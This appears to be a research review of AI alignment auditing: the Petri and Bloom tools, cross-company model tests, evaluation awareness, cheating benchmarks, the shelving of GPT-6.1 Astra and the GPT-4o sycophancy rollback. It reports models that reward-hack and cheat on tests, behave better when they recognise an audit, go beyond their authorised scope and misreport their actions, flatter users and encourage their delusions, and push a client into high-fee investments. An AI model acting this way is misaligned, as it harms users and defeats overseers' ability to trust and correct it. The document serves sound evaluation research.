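Petri searches broadly for faults. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It works in four stages: one model studies a description of the behaviour, a model then writes scenarios that might provoke it, an auditor runs them, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate:

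$$E = \frac{\text{number of conversations scoring 7 or more}}{\text{total number of conversations}}$$

If 12 of 100 conversations score at least 7, the elicitation rate is 12%. The team measured four behaviours, including sycophancy towards users with delusions, in 16 models. They needed only a few days to design and generate the tests.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Because there were so few transcripts, the plausible range for the higher figure is roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The team had also refined the judge's instructions using these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.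 Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scorers most consistently on very low and very high scores, so its errors affect the elicitation rate less than the correlation might suggest.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could measure quirks they had planted. They gave a model hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, and ran 50 conversations with this version and 50 with the ordinary model. The auditor and the judge could not see the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

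Bloom had a description of each quirk in this test, so the result shows that it can measure known faults but not that it would discover unknown ones. Quirks that come from direct instructions may also be more consistent than those a model learns from biased labels.

Audit results also depend on the auditor. For a quirk called "increasing pep", most auditors produced a gap of about 6 points between the altered and ordinary models, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only 1 point. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the auditor failed to provoke the behaviour.

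### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. Bowman and colleagues had a version of Claude Opus 4 audit GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, along with Anthropic's own models, and reviewed the results partly by hand.

They found that o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests. In one conversation, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 to move a client into investments with higher fees. The client was a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income and had worried about volatility. GPT-4.1 recommended putting 55% of her money in shares and similar assets, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency.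 It estimated her fees would rise from about 1% to about 3% of her money.

GPT-4.1 did what its user wanted, so its intent fidelity was high by a narrow definition. An audit that counts this as a failure also judges the model by how it treats other people. Collecting fewer preference labels from advisers, or choosing them better, would not settle whose interests should come first.

Every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. In the most serious cases, a simulated user showed signs of psychosis or mania. The model usually began by challenging the user's delusional beliefs and suggesting that they seek help, but after the user ignored this for a few turns, it started encouraging the beliefs. Comparing answers to single messages would probably not reveal this change.

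OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions designed to expose false statements. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Which behaviour users would prefer depends on how much a wrong answer would harm them.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons because their tests did not treat all the models equally. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused prompts that people had found while attacking OpenAI's models, so it did not target weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic's audit used a text-only tool-use system that its engineers had designed around Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of transcripts, which made the results of the more complicated scenarios harder to interpret. Bowman and colleagues did not publish scores for strategic deception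 or self-preservation, partly because the auditor often failed to set up the relevant scenarios properly.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would with real users. If it recognises a share *a* of the scenarios and always behaves well in those, the audit will find

$$f_{\text{observed}} = (1-a)\,f$$

where *f* is the rate of bad behaviour when the model does not suspect a test. With a true rate of 10% and a model that recognises 40% of the scenarios, the audit will find 6%. This assumes that the scenarios it recognises are otherwise like the rest.

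Simulated users' messages contain many clues that a conversation is a test. Anthropic compared messages written by Petri's auditor with real chat messages and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions. Some audits also contained messages dated 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as out of date.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed instructions and a classifier that flags unrealistic messages for the auditor to rewrite. Together, the two changes reduced by a median of 47.3% the rate at which Claude models recognised a test. In the example above, a cut of that size would lower *a* from 40% to 21% and raise the observed rate from 6% to 7.9%. But the team worked mainly from cases where the models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test, and has no firm evidence on how much unstated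 recognition fell.

Greater realism also made some results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions after the changes, but the researchers found from the transcripts that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more ordinary material.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, by Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), measures how easily a reader can tell audits from real use. When the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the "realism win rate" of its transcripts rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean that audits and real use looked equally realistic. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have distorted the main result much in this case.

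Anthropic has since added an option to run Petri with the same system prompt and supporting software that a model uses in deployment. It has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to make the tool independent of any developer.

### Cheating in current models

Newer audits show that models still differ widely in how faithfully they carry out a task. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, publishes independent test results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the work. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios were:

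| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate of cheating can matter for a model that people use all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's argument that developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%". If a model had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. With a 4.1% chance at each opportunity, that figure would be 98%.

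The tracker's other tests rank developers differently. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated the most, but two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks on them succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives attack success rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

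Cheating rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest rate on CheatBench, where Grok scored 78% and Gemini 75%, but it was nearly three times Claude's rate in Gray Swan's test. Models differ greatly on both benchmarks, but neither benchmark measures a model's general probability of cheating.

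Gray Swan attributes much of this behaviour to training that rewards a model for passing a check, because the model can learn to pass without doing the task. ImpossibleBench exposed the same weakness by using tasks that models cannot pass honestly. These checks are often automatic tests, so a high cheating rate does not necessarily mean that a developer collected too few preference labels. Better checks may reduce cheating more than further comparisons of finished answers would.

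### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

The reported faults were failures to follow intent. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. In some tests, it went beyond its task without asking or gave an inaccurate account of its actions. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The press accounts give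 neither the names nor the scores of those evaluations, so the size of the decline is unclear.

The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between greater persistence and avoiding unsafe or unauthorised actions. A person who compared only the finished work might well prefer the more persistent model. To label the comparison correctly, they would need to see what each model did along the way and know what the user had authorised.

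GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. But a model can complete a task honestly and still take steps its user did not authorise, so this result does not show whether OpenAI has corrected the earlier model's faults.

### GPT-4o and the reward for user approval

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest public case of plentiful feedback that rewarded the wrong behaviour. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it to ChatGPT users on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

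OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

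With two signals, the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

where *w* is the weight on users' ratings. OpenAI has not published its weights, but a hypothetical case shows how a modest change can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1.0 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 1.5 points higher on users' ratings. At *w* = 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.5 points. At *w* = 0.5, it raises the total by 0.25. The reversal comes at *w* = 0.4.

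More ratings would not have prevented this, because the error was treating users' approval as a sign of what was good for them. Active selection of which conversations users rated would not have prevented it either if users were still asked the same question.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. The A/B tests partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the source of the training signal also helped score the result, as in many selection studies.

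Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules discouraged it and the company's researchers had already discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update because users in the trials liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

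A few people's impressions had therefore been more informative than far more user ratings. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that alignment tests can now stop a launch.

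### Auditing the effect of the labels

None of these audits compared models that differed only in how many preference labels they trained on or how developers chose them. GPT-5 and Grok-4, for example, also differ in size, pretraining data, reward signals and safety training, so their audit scores don't show whether either would have behaved better with more human labels. Even the GPT-4o update combined several changes, so its effects cannot all be attributed to the new ratings.

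A matched audit would start with one supervised fine-tuned model and train copies of it identically except for the labels. One group of copies would learn from the full set of human labels, another from a smaller selected set, and a third from an equally small random set. The policies from ActiveUltraFeedback would suit a first test of selection rules, but an AI judge provided their labels, so comparing selective human feedback with full RLHF would require new training runs on human labels.

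The auditor would then run the same Bloom scenarios on every policy, and people would check a random sample of transcripts without knowing which labels each policy had learned from. Gupta and colleagues' benchmarks used 300 conversations per model for each behaviour. If the elicitation rate were about 20% and the conversations were independent, a sample of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points between two policies.

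Results also vary between training runs, as the collapsed policies in Oh and colleagues' study showed. Suppose the elicitation rate had a standard deviation of 5 points across repeats of the same training recipe. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 4 points, however many conversations the auditor ran. Detecting a small loss of intent fidelity would therefore require repeating the training as well as the testing.
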